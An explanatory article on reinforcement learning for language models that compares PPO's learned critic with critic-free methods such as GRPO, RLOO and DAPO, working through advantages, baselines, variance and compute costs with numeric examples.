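# What language-model training loses and gains when it drops the learned critic

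## How reinforcement learning trains a language model and what the critic does

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response, a scoring procedure grades it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers use it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text from the internet. They first used it to make models follow instructions, and later to make them better at mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools.

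For years the standard algorithm for training language models with reinforcement learning was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, alongside the model. The critic predicts from a partly written response how well the finished response will score. Since 2024 many developers have dropped the critic, and in 2026 some brought it back for long agent tasks.

### The training loop

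The language model being trained is called the policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. Sampling tokens one after another until the response ends produces a rollout. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written up to step $t$, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. When the model works as an agent, a rollout can span many turns and include the results of its tool calls.

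The score usually comes once, at the end of the rollout, and is then called an outcome reward. For a mathematics problem or a piece of code, it can come from a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs unit tests, and typically returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. No such program can judge how helpful an explanation is, so developers train a reward model instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes the best-known method, and OpenAI later reused the paper's methods for ChatGPT. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers then trained a 6-billion-parameter network to output one number per response, with a loss that shrinks as the preferred response in each pair scores further above the other.

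A reward model only approximates what the labelers wanted, and a policy trained hard against it can drift towards text that scores well but isn't what they wanted. The usual safeguard is a penalty on distance from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Training subtracts $\beta \log\left(\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\right)$ from the reward at each token, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. This is called the KL penalty because the log ratio, averaged over rollouts, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength; InstructGPT used 0.02. Verifiers are harder to exploit, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, notes that many developers who train reasoning models switch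 the penalty off.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

PPO belongs to a family of algorithms that follow the policy gradient, an estimate of how to change the weights $\theta$ to raise the expected reward:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes token $a_t$ more likely in its context. The size of its coefficient $\hat{A}_t$ sets how far the weights move along that direction, and a negative $\hat{A}_t$ reverses the step, making the token less likely.

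The simplest choice for that number is the reward of the whole rollout, which works on average but is very noisy. Suppose the policy already solves a prompt nine times in ten, and rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure. In ten such rollouts, the nine successes each raise the probability of everything they contain with weight 1, including blunders and filler, and the failure has no effect. Subtracting 0.9, the expected reward on this prompt, gives each success a weight of +0.1 and the failure a weight of −0.9. The sum of the squared weights, a rough guide to the noise, falls from 9 to 0.9.

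The subtracted number is called the baseline. As long as it does not depend on the action it helps to score, it leaves the average update unchanged, so subtracting it reduces noise without adding systematic error. A running average of recent rewards can serve as the baseline, but it does not account for some prompts being harder than others. GRPO and RLOO, the two most widely used critic-free methods, calculate the baseline from the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. PPO uses the critic, which can supply a different baseline at every token.

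### Value function, advantage and one-step error

What the critic tries to learn is the value function $V(s_t)$, the reward the policy can expect from here on if it continues from the partial response $s_t$. With a 0-or-1 outcome reward and no KL penalty, this is simply the probability that the response will turn out correct. The advantage of an action is the expected reward after taking it minus the value before it. For language models this has an unusually simple form, because adding a token to a text leads to exactly one new text. If the value function is exact, the advantage of a token equals

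$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step, zero everywhere but at the end in the simplest case. (Reinforcement learning often adds a discount for later rewards. Training on language models usually leaves it out, and so do the formulas here.) The quantity $\delta_t$ is the one-step error: the amount by which the prediction had to change after one more token.

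A real critic is not exact, and this leaves a choice. One can use $\delta_t$ as it stands and so rely on the critic's next prediction in place of the reward the rollout actually obtained, a practice with the name bootstrapping. Or one can wait for the outcome and subtract only the prediction at step $t$. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, joined the two options with a single dial, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1. Their estimator, GAE for short, adds up the one-step errors from step $t$ onwards with shrinking weights:

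$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$, only the first term remains. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel in pairs, leaving the actual outcome minus $V(s_t)$.

Schulman and colleagues used a value function to teach simulated two-legged and four-legged robots to run, and their reasons also apply to language models. The noise of the plain estimate grows with the horizon, the number of actions before the reward arrives, because the effect of any one action is obscured by the effects of all the others. A value function lets the algorithm judge an action before the delayed reward arrives. They presented this as an answer to the credit assignment problem, which is working out which actions caused a result. They also considered the bias from an inaccurate value function worse than noise. More samples average out noise,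 but a biased estimate can lead the algorithm to settle on a poor policy however many samples it gets.

### A three-step response that fails

Suppose a model works through a problem in three steps and gets the final answer wrong, so the reward is 0. The critic predicts a 0.5 chance of success before the first step, 0.8 after the first step, and 0.2 after the second.

| Step | Prediction before | Prediction after | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
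|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.45 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.79 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 (actual reward) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the second step gets most of the blame. The first step gets a positive weight even though the response failed, because it raised the predicted chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. Perhaps it set up the right equation and the second step then made an algebra error. The third step gets a small penalty for losing what little chance was left. The three advantages add up to −0.5, which is the final reward minus the initial prediction, so the critic has divided that shortfall among the steps.

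With $\lambda = 1$ the second step still gets the largest penalty, but the first step now gets −0.5, so training makes a good opening less likely. This error is noise that averages out over many rollouts. If the chance of success after that opening really is 0.8, four out of five rollouts that start this way succeed and give the first step +0.5, and one in five fails and gives it −0.5. The average is +0.3, which $\lambda = 0$ produced from a single rollout, so an accurate critic reduces the number of rollouts needed.

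The critic helps in this way only if it is accurate. If the true chance of success after the first step was 0.3 rather than the critic's 0.8, the step was a mistake and its correct advantage is −0.2. With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate stays at +0.3, and collecting more rollouts does not help until the critic improves. With $\lambda = 1$ the estimates average out to the correct −0.2 over many rollouts, because the first step's estimate never uses the 0.8. How much a critic can contribute beyond a good baseline therefore depends on how well it predicts success from the middle of a response.

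Intermediate values of $\lambda$ mix the two. In this example, the first step gets a positive advantage only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.44. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models, and here it produces a result close to that of $\lambda = 1$, but only because the example has three steps. If each step is a token, a one-step error 100 tokens ahead has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. In a response of thousands of tokens, the final reward therefore has almost no direct influence on the advantages of early tokens, which come nearly entirely from the critic's predictions at nearby tokens.

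### PPO's two losses

PPO uses these advantages to update the policy, and the same rollouts to update the critic. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch of rollouts, since generating fresh ones is expensive. Doing this with the plain policy gradient often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. Their remedy starts from the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, the probability of a token under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the rollout. PPO then maximises the average over all tokens of

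$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

where "clip" holds the ratio within the stated range and $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. The update can raise its probability to 0.12, and beyond that point the objective is flat and that token gives no further push. For a negative advantage the floor is 0.08. The minimum makes the limit one-sided: if earlier steps have moved a token in the wrong direction, even far outside the range, the gradient that brings it back stays active.

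On seven simulated robotics tasks, the clipped version with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82 on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The version with no limit on the update averaged −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

Clipping is independent of the critic, although PPO uses both. GRPO keeps the clipping and drops the critic. According to Lambert, language models are commonly trained with a single gradient step per batch. The ratio is then 1 at the update, so clipping has no effect. A comparison between PPO and a critic-free method therefore isolates the critic's effect only if the rest of the set-up is the same.

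The critic's own loss is ordinary regression. For each position in each rollout, training reduces the squared error

$$\left(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{G}_t\right)^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the critic's weights and $\hat{G}_t$ for the target. The target is either the reward that actually followed or a mixture of that reward and the critic's earlier predictions, computed with GAE. In the failed example above, the pure outcome version would pull all three predictions towards 0, including the 0.8 that may have been right. Only other rollouts through similar text, some of them successful, keep such a prediction up. Since nearly every long partial response is unique, the critic has to generalise from texts that resemble one another.

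The critic's target also changes during training, whereas the reward model, which scores finished responses, stays fixed. The value of a partial response depends on how well the current policy finishes it, so each improvement in the policy makes the critic's old predictions a little out of date. PPO therefore retrains the critic on every batch.

The critic is built almost the same way as the policy. It is a language model whose output layer produces a single number at each token instead of a score for every word in the vocabulary, so one pass over a finished rollout yields all its predictions. OpenAI's researchers started InstructGPT's critic from the reward model's weights, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) does the same. Others start from the policy's weights and replace the output layer.

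### What the critic costs

A standard PPO run keeps four models in memory:

- the policy, which generates the rollouts and changes with every update
- the critic, which also changes with every update
- the reward model, frozen (a verifier can take its place, which removes this one)
- the reference model, frozen, and unnecessary if there is no KL penalty

The frozen models take comparatively little memory. They need only their weights and some working space, and engineers can compress them or move them to other machines. A trained model also needs a gradient for every weight, the optimiser's running averages, and each layer's intermediate results. A common setup uses 16-bit weights and gradients, 32-bit master copies of the weights, and the Adam optimiser's two 32-bit averages, which together take 16 bytes per parameter, against 2 for a frozen model. With four models of 7 billion parameters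 each, the policy and the critic take about 112 gigabytes apiece and the two frozen models about 14 apiece. Removing the critic reduces the total from 252 gigabytes to 140, not counting the intermediate results.

The critic also adds computation. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the computation in PPO and its rivals by component. The critic makes one forward pass over each rollout to make predictions, then a forward and a backward pass to learn from it. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward one. With four models of equal size, the total outside generation is nine forward-pass equivalents per token, and the critic accounts for four of them. Dropping the critic reduces training time by a smaller proportion, because the policy still has to write each rollout token by token,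 and this stage often takes the longest.

The critic does not have to be as large as the policy. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers paired a policy of 175 billion parameters with a critic of 6 billion. Reward models of 175 billion had been unstable in training, which made them poor starting points for a critic, and using that size for both the reward model and the critic would have greatly increased the computation. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion reward models led to policies that were just as strong. These results came from responses of at most about a thousand tokens, scored by a learned reward model, so they are little evidence of whether a small critic could follow a long proof written by a much larger policy. In practice, critics have mostly been about as large as the policy. DeepSeek's researchers gave the resulting overhead as a reason for adopting GRPO in *DeepSeek-R1*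 (2025), the report on their widely copied reasoning model. They granted that PPO can perform comparably if well tuned, but said the tuning takes more computation.

Besta and colleagues argue for using a critic, despite the resources it requires, because it makes the updates less noisy and lets credit differ from token to token. The three-step example shows how a critic could do both if its predictions are good. Good predictions are hard to achieve with large language models, but it is easy to sample many responses to one prompt, whereas repeated attempts at one task were not easy to collect with robots. What does the critic contribute in practice, and what replaces it when developers remove it?

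## How group-relative and leave-one-out methods work without a critic

Critic-free methods replace the critic's prediction with a measurement, usually the average score of several responses to the same prompt. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) used this idea in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* to train a network that plans routes for the travelling salesman problem. They built on REINFORCE, an early, simple policy-gradient algorithm that multiplies the gradient for a whole response by its reward, usually after subtracting a baseline.

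Two papers from February 2024 applied the idea to language models. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) adapted REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek's researchers dropped the critic partly to save memory and compute, and partly because they thought it hard to train one that is accurate at every token when the reward model usually scores only the last token.

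### One training update

GRPO and RLOO go through the same steps:

1. The training code draws a batch of prompts.
2. The current policy writes $G$ complete responses to each prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per prompt, and *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 16.
3. A verifier or a reward model scores each response, giving rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
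4. The code compares each reward with the others in its group, which gives one advantage $\hat{A}_i$ per response.
5. Every token of response $i$ receives the advantage $\hat{A}_i$, and the optimiser takes one or more gradient steps. The next update starts with fresh responses.

PPO's value predictions, its GAE calculation and the critic's regression loss all drop out.

### The advantage in a group of eight

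Write $\bar{r}$ for the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation. GRPO uses

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", which leaves out the division:

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

RLOO compares each response with the mean of the others only:

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

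Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other seven responses from each response's reward. For a correct response, one of the other seven is correct, so its advantage is $1 - 1/7$. For an incorrect response, two of the other seven are correct, so its advantage is $0 - 2/7$.

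| Method | Each of the 2 correct responses | Each of the 6 incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 |

The RLOO numbers are the Dr. GRPO numbers times 8/7. This holds for any rewards. If $b_i$ is the mean of the other responses, the group's total reward is $r_i + (G-1)b_i$, and dividing by $G$ to get $\bar{r}$ gives

$$r_i - \bar{r} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

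The factor is the same for every response and every prompt, so a small change in the learning rate cancels it. Dr. GRPO's baseline includes the reward of the response being scored, but the algebra shows that this only shrinks the advantages slightly.

GRPO's division by $\sigma$ changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others, because $\sigma$ differs from group to group. The division doubles the advantages in a group with four correct responses out of eight and triples them in a group with one.

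### One number for the whole response

Giving every token the same advantage is equivalent to treating the response as a single action, because the log probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. Ahmadian and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the reward is assigned to the complete response, so there is no need to model partial ones.

The drawback is that when a response opens well but fails because of a later algebra error, every token gets the same penalty, including those in the opening. Comparing responses still assigns some credit to individual steps. Suppose that in the group of eight, both correct responses and two of the incorrect ones begin with the same substitution. With Dr. GRPO's advantages, that opening receives a total of $2 \times 0.75 - 2 \times 0.25 = +1$, and the openings of the other four receive a total of −1. But this works directly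 only where responses share text. A thousand tokens in, no two responses are likely to be alike, so the policy has to learn what the successful ones have in common from many different examples.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which a second model scores every reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised step rewards that follow it. Most later work uses "GRPO" to mean the version with one reward per response.

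### Groups with identical rewards

When all eight responses are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the update. GRPO's formula then gives 0/0, which training code treats as zero. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $G$ is the number of responses. With eight responses, that is under 1% when $p = 0.5$, 43% when $p = 0.9$, and 66% when $p = 0.05$.

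Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44% of groups of eight would carry no signal, as would 17% of groups of 64. The model solved 11.2% of the problems either all 64 times or never, and they call these problems silent at any group size. That is a little too strong, because a model with a 1% success rate on a problem will fail all 64 attempts more often than not.

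Groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward are much more common in some training runs than in others. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics with GRPO and saw the share of rollouts in such groups rise from about 60% to over 80%. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, reports 15.75%. The share tends to grow during training as the policy learns to solve more of its prompts. These groups introduce no systematic error in RLOO, because mixed groups compensate for them on average, but they waste rollouts and leave fewer prompts to average over.

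The usual response to groups whose rewards are all the same is dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* introduced. The training code samples more prompts than it needs, discards those groups, and continues until the batch is full. *DAPO* added dynamic sampling as the last of five changes to plain GRPO. It raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of the five.

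Dynamic sampling needs more rollouts, but how much time they add is less clear. ByteDance's researchers argue that the longest responses take up most of the generation time anyway, so extra prompts need not slow training down. In *MR-IQA-2*, dynamic sampling took 1.87 times as many rollouts and 39.5% more time per epoch. Accuracy improved slightly, but the researchers went back to GRPO because they could not spare the extra time. Xu and Ding warn that the "steps" reported in published results normally count only the updates, while the sampling behind them can be several times larger. So although *DAPO* beat DeepSeek's earlier result in half the training steps, it did not necessarily use half the computation.

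Dynamic sampling also changes which prompts the policy learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that a fixed-size group of rollouts on a hard prompt rarely contains both successes and failures, so training shifts towards problems of medium difficulty. The paper instead samples more rollouts for hard prompts, but the number needed rises quickly as the success rate $p$ falls. By Xu and Ding's formula, getting at least one success and one failure takes $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ rollouts on average, which is about 10 when $p$ is 10% and about 100 when it is 1%.

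*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) makes another objection. On a prompt with a 5% success rate, a wrong response is usually in an all-wrong group and gets an advantage of zero. With groups of eight, filtering out the all-wrong groups makes the average penalty on the remaining wrong responses more than three times as large, but hardly changes the average advantage of correct responses. The paper concludes that on hard prompts the policy mostly learns to avoid mistakes it has made, and learns too little from its rare successes. The averages alone don't show this, because filtering also raises the share of correct responses from 5% to about 15%, and the advantages in each remaining group still add up to zero.

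*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), which used groups of eight, found that dynamic sampling held back further improvement once accuracy had peaked around step 75. The paper's explanation is that dynamic sampling can remove a prompt's correct responses and leave only inferior ones to compare. But the filter in *DAPO* keeps or drops whole groups, so either the explanation is wrong or the paper's implementation differed from the original.

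### Other differences between PPO and GRPO runs

A run labelled GRPO usually differs from one labelled PPO in more than the baseline. The original descriptions of the methods make different choices on at least four other points:

| | PPO | GRPO | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing advantages by a standard deviation | often, over the batch | over the group | no | no | over the group |
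| Clipping the probability ratio | symmetric | symmetric | none | symmetric | looser upwards |
| KL penalty | in each token's reward | separate term in the loss | in the response's reward | none | none |
| Length averaging | tokens count equally | responses count equally | tokens count equally | tokens count equally | tokens in a group count equally |

GRPO's original loss averages over the tokens of each response and then over responses. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 500 tokens and the other 5,000, each token of the longer response gets a tenth as much penalty. The averaging therefore favours longer responses when they are wrong and shorter ones when they are correct. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested Dr. GRPO, which replaces the response length with a constant, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's wrong answers were substantially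 shorter than with GRPO, but Dr. GRPO also drops the division by $\sigma$, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the length term.

Dropping the critic does not cause this bias. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined five popular open implementations of PPO and found that all of them also average by response length, although PPO's formula does not. Comparing a corrected critic-free method with one of these implementations therefore measures the effect of the correction as well as the effect of dropping the critic.

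The effect of clipping depends on how many gradient steps the optimiser takes per batch. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average in their preference-training runs, and removing it did no noticeable harm. ByteDance's researchers took 16 steps per batch on much longer responses. They thought the usual limit of 0.2 restricted exploration, because it lets a rare token gain very little probability in one round. They raised the upper limit to 0.28 and gained two percentage points.

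The placement of the KL penalty determines whether the baseline applies to it. RLOO includes the penalty in the reward, so the group comparison covers it too. *DeepSeekMath* moved it into the loss to keep the advantage calculation simple. Lambert considers this placement and the use of clipping the main practical differences between GRPO and RLOO.

The ablation in *DAPO* gives a sense of how large such effects can be. Plain GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter model reached 30% on AIME 2024, against 47% for DeepSeek's own run on the same base model. The ByteDance team then added changes one at a time:

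- leaving truncated responses out of the loss (36%)
- the looser upper clipping limit (38%)
- a gradual penalty for responses near the length limit (41%)
- equal weight for all tokens in a group (42%)
- dynamic sampling (50%)

The order of the changes may affect how much each one appears to contribute. But together they added 20 percentage points without altering the group-relative advantage formula. A gap of a few points between one PPO run and one GRPO run could easily come from choices like these.

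The names of these methods are used loosely. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains with what it calls GRPO but does not divide by the standard deviation, because its rewards are continuous and the division can exaggerate small differences between them. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) tests RLOO++, which combines the leave-one-out baseline with normalisation over the whole batch. Xu and Ding note that "PPO" is just as loose and can mean the full algorithm with its critic, only the clipped objective, or the wider training framework.

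### Restarts, repeated rollouts and waiting

Group methods need several rollouts that start from the same state. For a mathematics problem, the training code just sends the same text again. For an agent that edits files or places orders in a web shop, the system has to restore the whole environment for each rollout, which may not be possible with a live service. Larger groups also mean that the same number of rollouts covers fewer prompts. For example, 1,024 rollouts cover 128 prompts in groups of eight, but only 16 in groups of 64.

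The code cannot calculate any advantage in a group until the group's slowest rollout has finished. In a simulation of agent tasks by Xu and Ding, most rollouts took less than 133 seconds, but the last rollout in one group took 508. They also simulated filling a batch of 24 from 48 rollouts running in parallel. Waiting for the first three complete groups of eight took 486 seconds, while waiting for the first 24 individual rollouts took 112. The second figure somewhat overstates the benefit, since a system that always keeps the fastest rollouts will under-represent tasks that take long to solve.

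*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), proposed before GRPO or RLOO reached language models, needs only one extra response per prompt. The policy generates that response greedily, choosing the most probable token at every step, and the response's reward is the baseline. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1. If the greedy answer is wrong, a correct sample gets an advantage of +1 and an incorrect one gets 0. If the greedy answer is right, a correct sample gets 0 and an incorrect one gets −1. The baseline adds no bias because it does not depend on the sampled response, but with these rewards it is a crude estimate of the success rate.

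Single-rollout methods use past rewards instead. Rather than one running mean for all prompts, Xu and Ding keep a separate estimate $\hat{v}$ for each prompt and update it after every rollout:

$$\hat{v} \leftarrow \hat{v} + \eta\,(r - \hat{v})$$

The rate $\eta$ rises when the policy has changed a lot since it was last trained on the prompt, so old results fade faster. The advantage uses the estimate from before the update, so the estimate is independent of the current response. With an estimate of 0.25, a correct rollout gets +0.75 and an incorrect one −0.25, before normalisation over the batch. These match the Dr. GRPO values from the group of eight, but require only one new rollout. Training doesn't have to wait for a whole group to finish, and no signal is lost when every rollout in a group gets the same reward. However, the estimate may be out of date by the time the prompt comes round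 again, and Xu and Ding used eight rollouts per prompt to set starting values before training began.

On five mathematics competitions, the average accuracy of single answers was nearly the same with this method (56.0%) as with GRPO (55.7%). The accuracy of a majority vote over 32 answers rose more, from 60.4% with GRPO to 63.8%. The method also normalised advantages over the whole batch and sampled prompts of medium difficulty more often, so the running baseline may not account for all of that gain.

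## What theory says about bias, variance and long responses

PPO, GRPO and RLOO differ mainly in the number they subtract from the reward. The bias of the resulting gradient estimate is the gap between its average and the true policy gradient, and its variance is the scatter of single estimates around that average.

### Why a baseline adds no bias

Let $u_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ be the token gradient. Subtracting a baseline $b(s_t)$ adds $-b(s_t)\,u_t$ to the update. Averaged over all possible next tokens, $u_t$ is

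$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. Multiplying each gradient by $b(s_t)$ keeps the sum at zero, provided the baseline doesn't depend on which token the policy picks.

The baseline cannot depend on the token it helps to score or on anything that follows from that token. It can depend on other information, such as the prompt, the text so far and the rewards of other responses. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, a comparison of PPO and GRPO, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) even gave their critics reference solutions that the policy never saw.

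The group mean in GRPO and Dr. GRPO breaks this rule because it includes the reward of the response being scored. As the comparison with RLOO showed, this only shrinks the advantages by a fixed factor, so the average update still points in the right direction if the advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation.

### How the standard deviation reweights prompts

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the direction of the overall update. Prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves have a small standard deviation, so they get more weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias.

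Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$. In a very large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the prompt contributes $\nabla p / \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ to the gradient. This is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which is steepest near $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the prompts rather than the average success rate.

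Small groups weaken the effect. A mixed group of eight cannot have a standard deviation below 0.33, and groups without both a success and a failure drop out. The binomial distribution gives the average weight on a prompt's gradient:

| Success rate | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 8 | Dr. GRPO, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.875 |
| 10% or 90% | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.875 |
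| 1% or 99% | 10.1 | 2.6 | 0.875 |

With groups of eight responses, a prompt the model solves 1% of the time counts about 1.4 times as much as one it solves 50% of the time. With very large groups, it counts five times as much.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* concludes that the objective should not divide by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. That is right if the aim is to maximize the average success rate. A developer who cares most about hard prompts might want the extra weight this division gives them, although GRPO gives the same extra weight to prompts that are nearly solved. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as many PPO implementations do, scales all prompts equally.

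### Why the value function is a good baseline but not the best one

With $\lambda = 1$, a critic adds no bias either, since it serves only as a baseline. Its advantage over a group mean must then come from lower variance. The value function predicts the final reward with the smallest average squared error of any function of the text so far.

If a prompt has a 50% success rate, its reward has a variance of 0.25. Suppose that halfway through, half of the partial responses have a 90% chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt still leaves a variance of 0.25, while subtracting the value function leaves 0.09. Both leave the same variance at the first token, but near the end the value function leaves almost none.

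A group mean is also a noisy estimate of the prompt's success rate. RLOO averages the other $G-1$ rewards, which makes the variance of the advantage $G/(G-1)$ times what it would be if the success rate were known exactly, an increase of 14% for groups of eight. Eight responses therefore already provide most of the benefit of any prompt-level baseline. A critic can mainly add estimates of how the chance of success changes within a response.

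The best predictor of the reward is still not exactly the baseline with the least variance, because the scatter of the update also depends on the length of the gradient that the advantage multiplies. For a single action with gradient $u$ and reward $R$, Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the optimum:

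$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\|u\|^2 R\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|u\|^2\right]}$$

The baseline $b^*$ is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to actions with larger gradients. Any other baseline $b$ adds $\mathbb{E}[\|u\|^2](b - b^*)^2$ to the variance.

With two possible actions, the formula weights each action's reward by the probability of the other action. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and leads to success, and the only alternative leads to failure. The value is 0.9, but the optimal baseline is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$. If the policy's only weight is the difference between the two tokens' scores before the model turns them into probabilities, the token gradients are 0.1 and −0.9.

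| Baseline | Update after the good token | Update after the bad token | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the value) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.058 |
| 0 (no baseline) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 (the optimum) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

All three average 0.09, the true gradient, but using the value function as the baseline gives higher variance than using no baseline. This example is extreme because a single choice determines the reward and the unlikely token is always the bad one. Greensmith and colleagues show that the average value is a good baseline when the squared gradient length and the reward are nearly independent. Complete responses are probably closer to that case, since any particular response, right or wrong, is very unlikely.

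For responses of many tokens, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, wrote out the exact optimum. It equals the value function under two conditions: token gradients at different positions are perpendicular, and the length of a token gradient depends only on the preceding text. Transformers violate the second condition badly. Measured at the model's output scores, the squared length of a token gradient is

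$$1 - 2\,\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)^2$$

If one token has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the squared length of the log-probability gradient with respect to the logits is 0.0002 for the first and 1.96 for the second. How much avoidable variance the value function fails to remove therefore depends on how strongly gradient length correlates with success.

Computing the exact optimum would take a separate gradient for every token, so Li and colleagues approximate it. At each position, they average the group's rewards, weighting each response by its squared token gradients up to that point. This gives a baseline that varies from token to token without a critic.

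The derivation assumes that token gradients within a response tend to point the same way. This is false on average, at least when the responses come from the current policy. Each token gradient then averages zero given the text before it, so the expected inner product of any two is exactly zero. Inner products weighted by the reward can still be nonzero, but the practical formula is a heuristic, not a proven optimum.

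Qwen3-8B-Base trained with the method averaged 61.5% across four mathematics benchmarks, against 57.0% with GRPO, taking the peak score in each case. The main comparison did not include a learned critic, so it is not evidence that the value function's theoretical shortfall matters in practice.

### Why long responses are noisy

With one reward $R$ at the end and no baseline, the gradient estimate from a rollout of $T$ tokens is $R \sum_t u_t$. The sum behaves like a random walk: each step averages zero, but the squared distance from the start grows with the number of steps. Wei and colleagues turn this into a bound. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the squared length of a token gradient averages at most $C$, then

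$$\text{Var}(\hat{g}) \le \mathbb{E}\left[R^2 \Big\|\sum_t u_t\Big\|^2\right] \le \sum_t \mathbb{E}\|u_t\|^2 \le CT$$

The second step holds because $R^2 \le 1$ and the cross products between positions average zero. The bound grows linearly with response length. If rewards arrived at every step and accumulated, it would grow with the cube of the length.

Some tokens add more noise than others. By the formula for squared length, a position where one token has a probability of 0.99 contributes 0.02 on average, while an even choice between two tokens contributes 0.5. About 25 near-certain tokens therefore add as much noise as one even choice, so a long proof full of routine algebra may be less noisy than its token count suggests.

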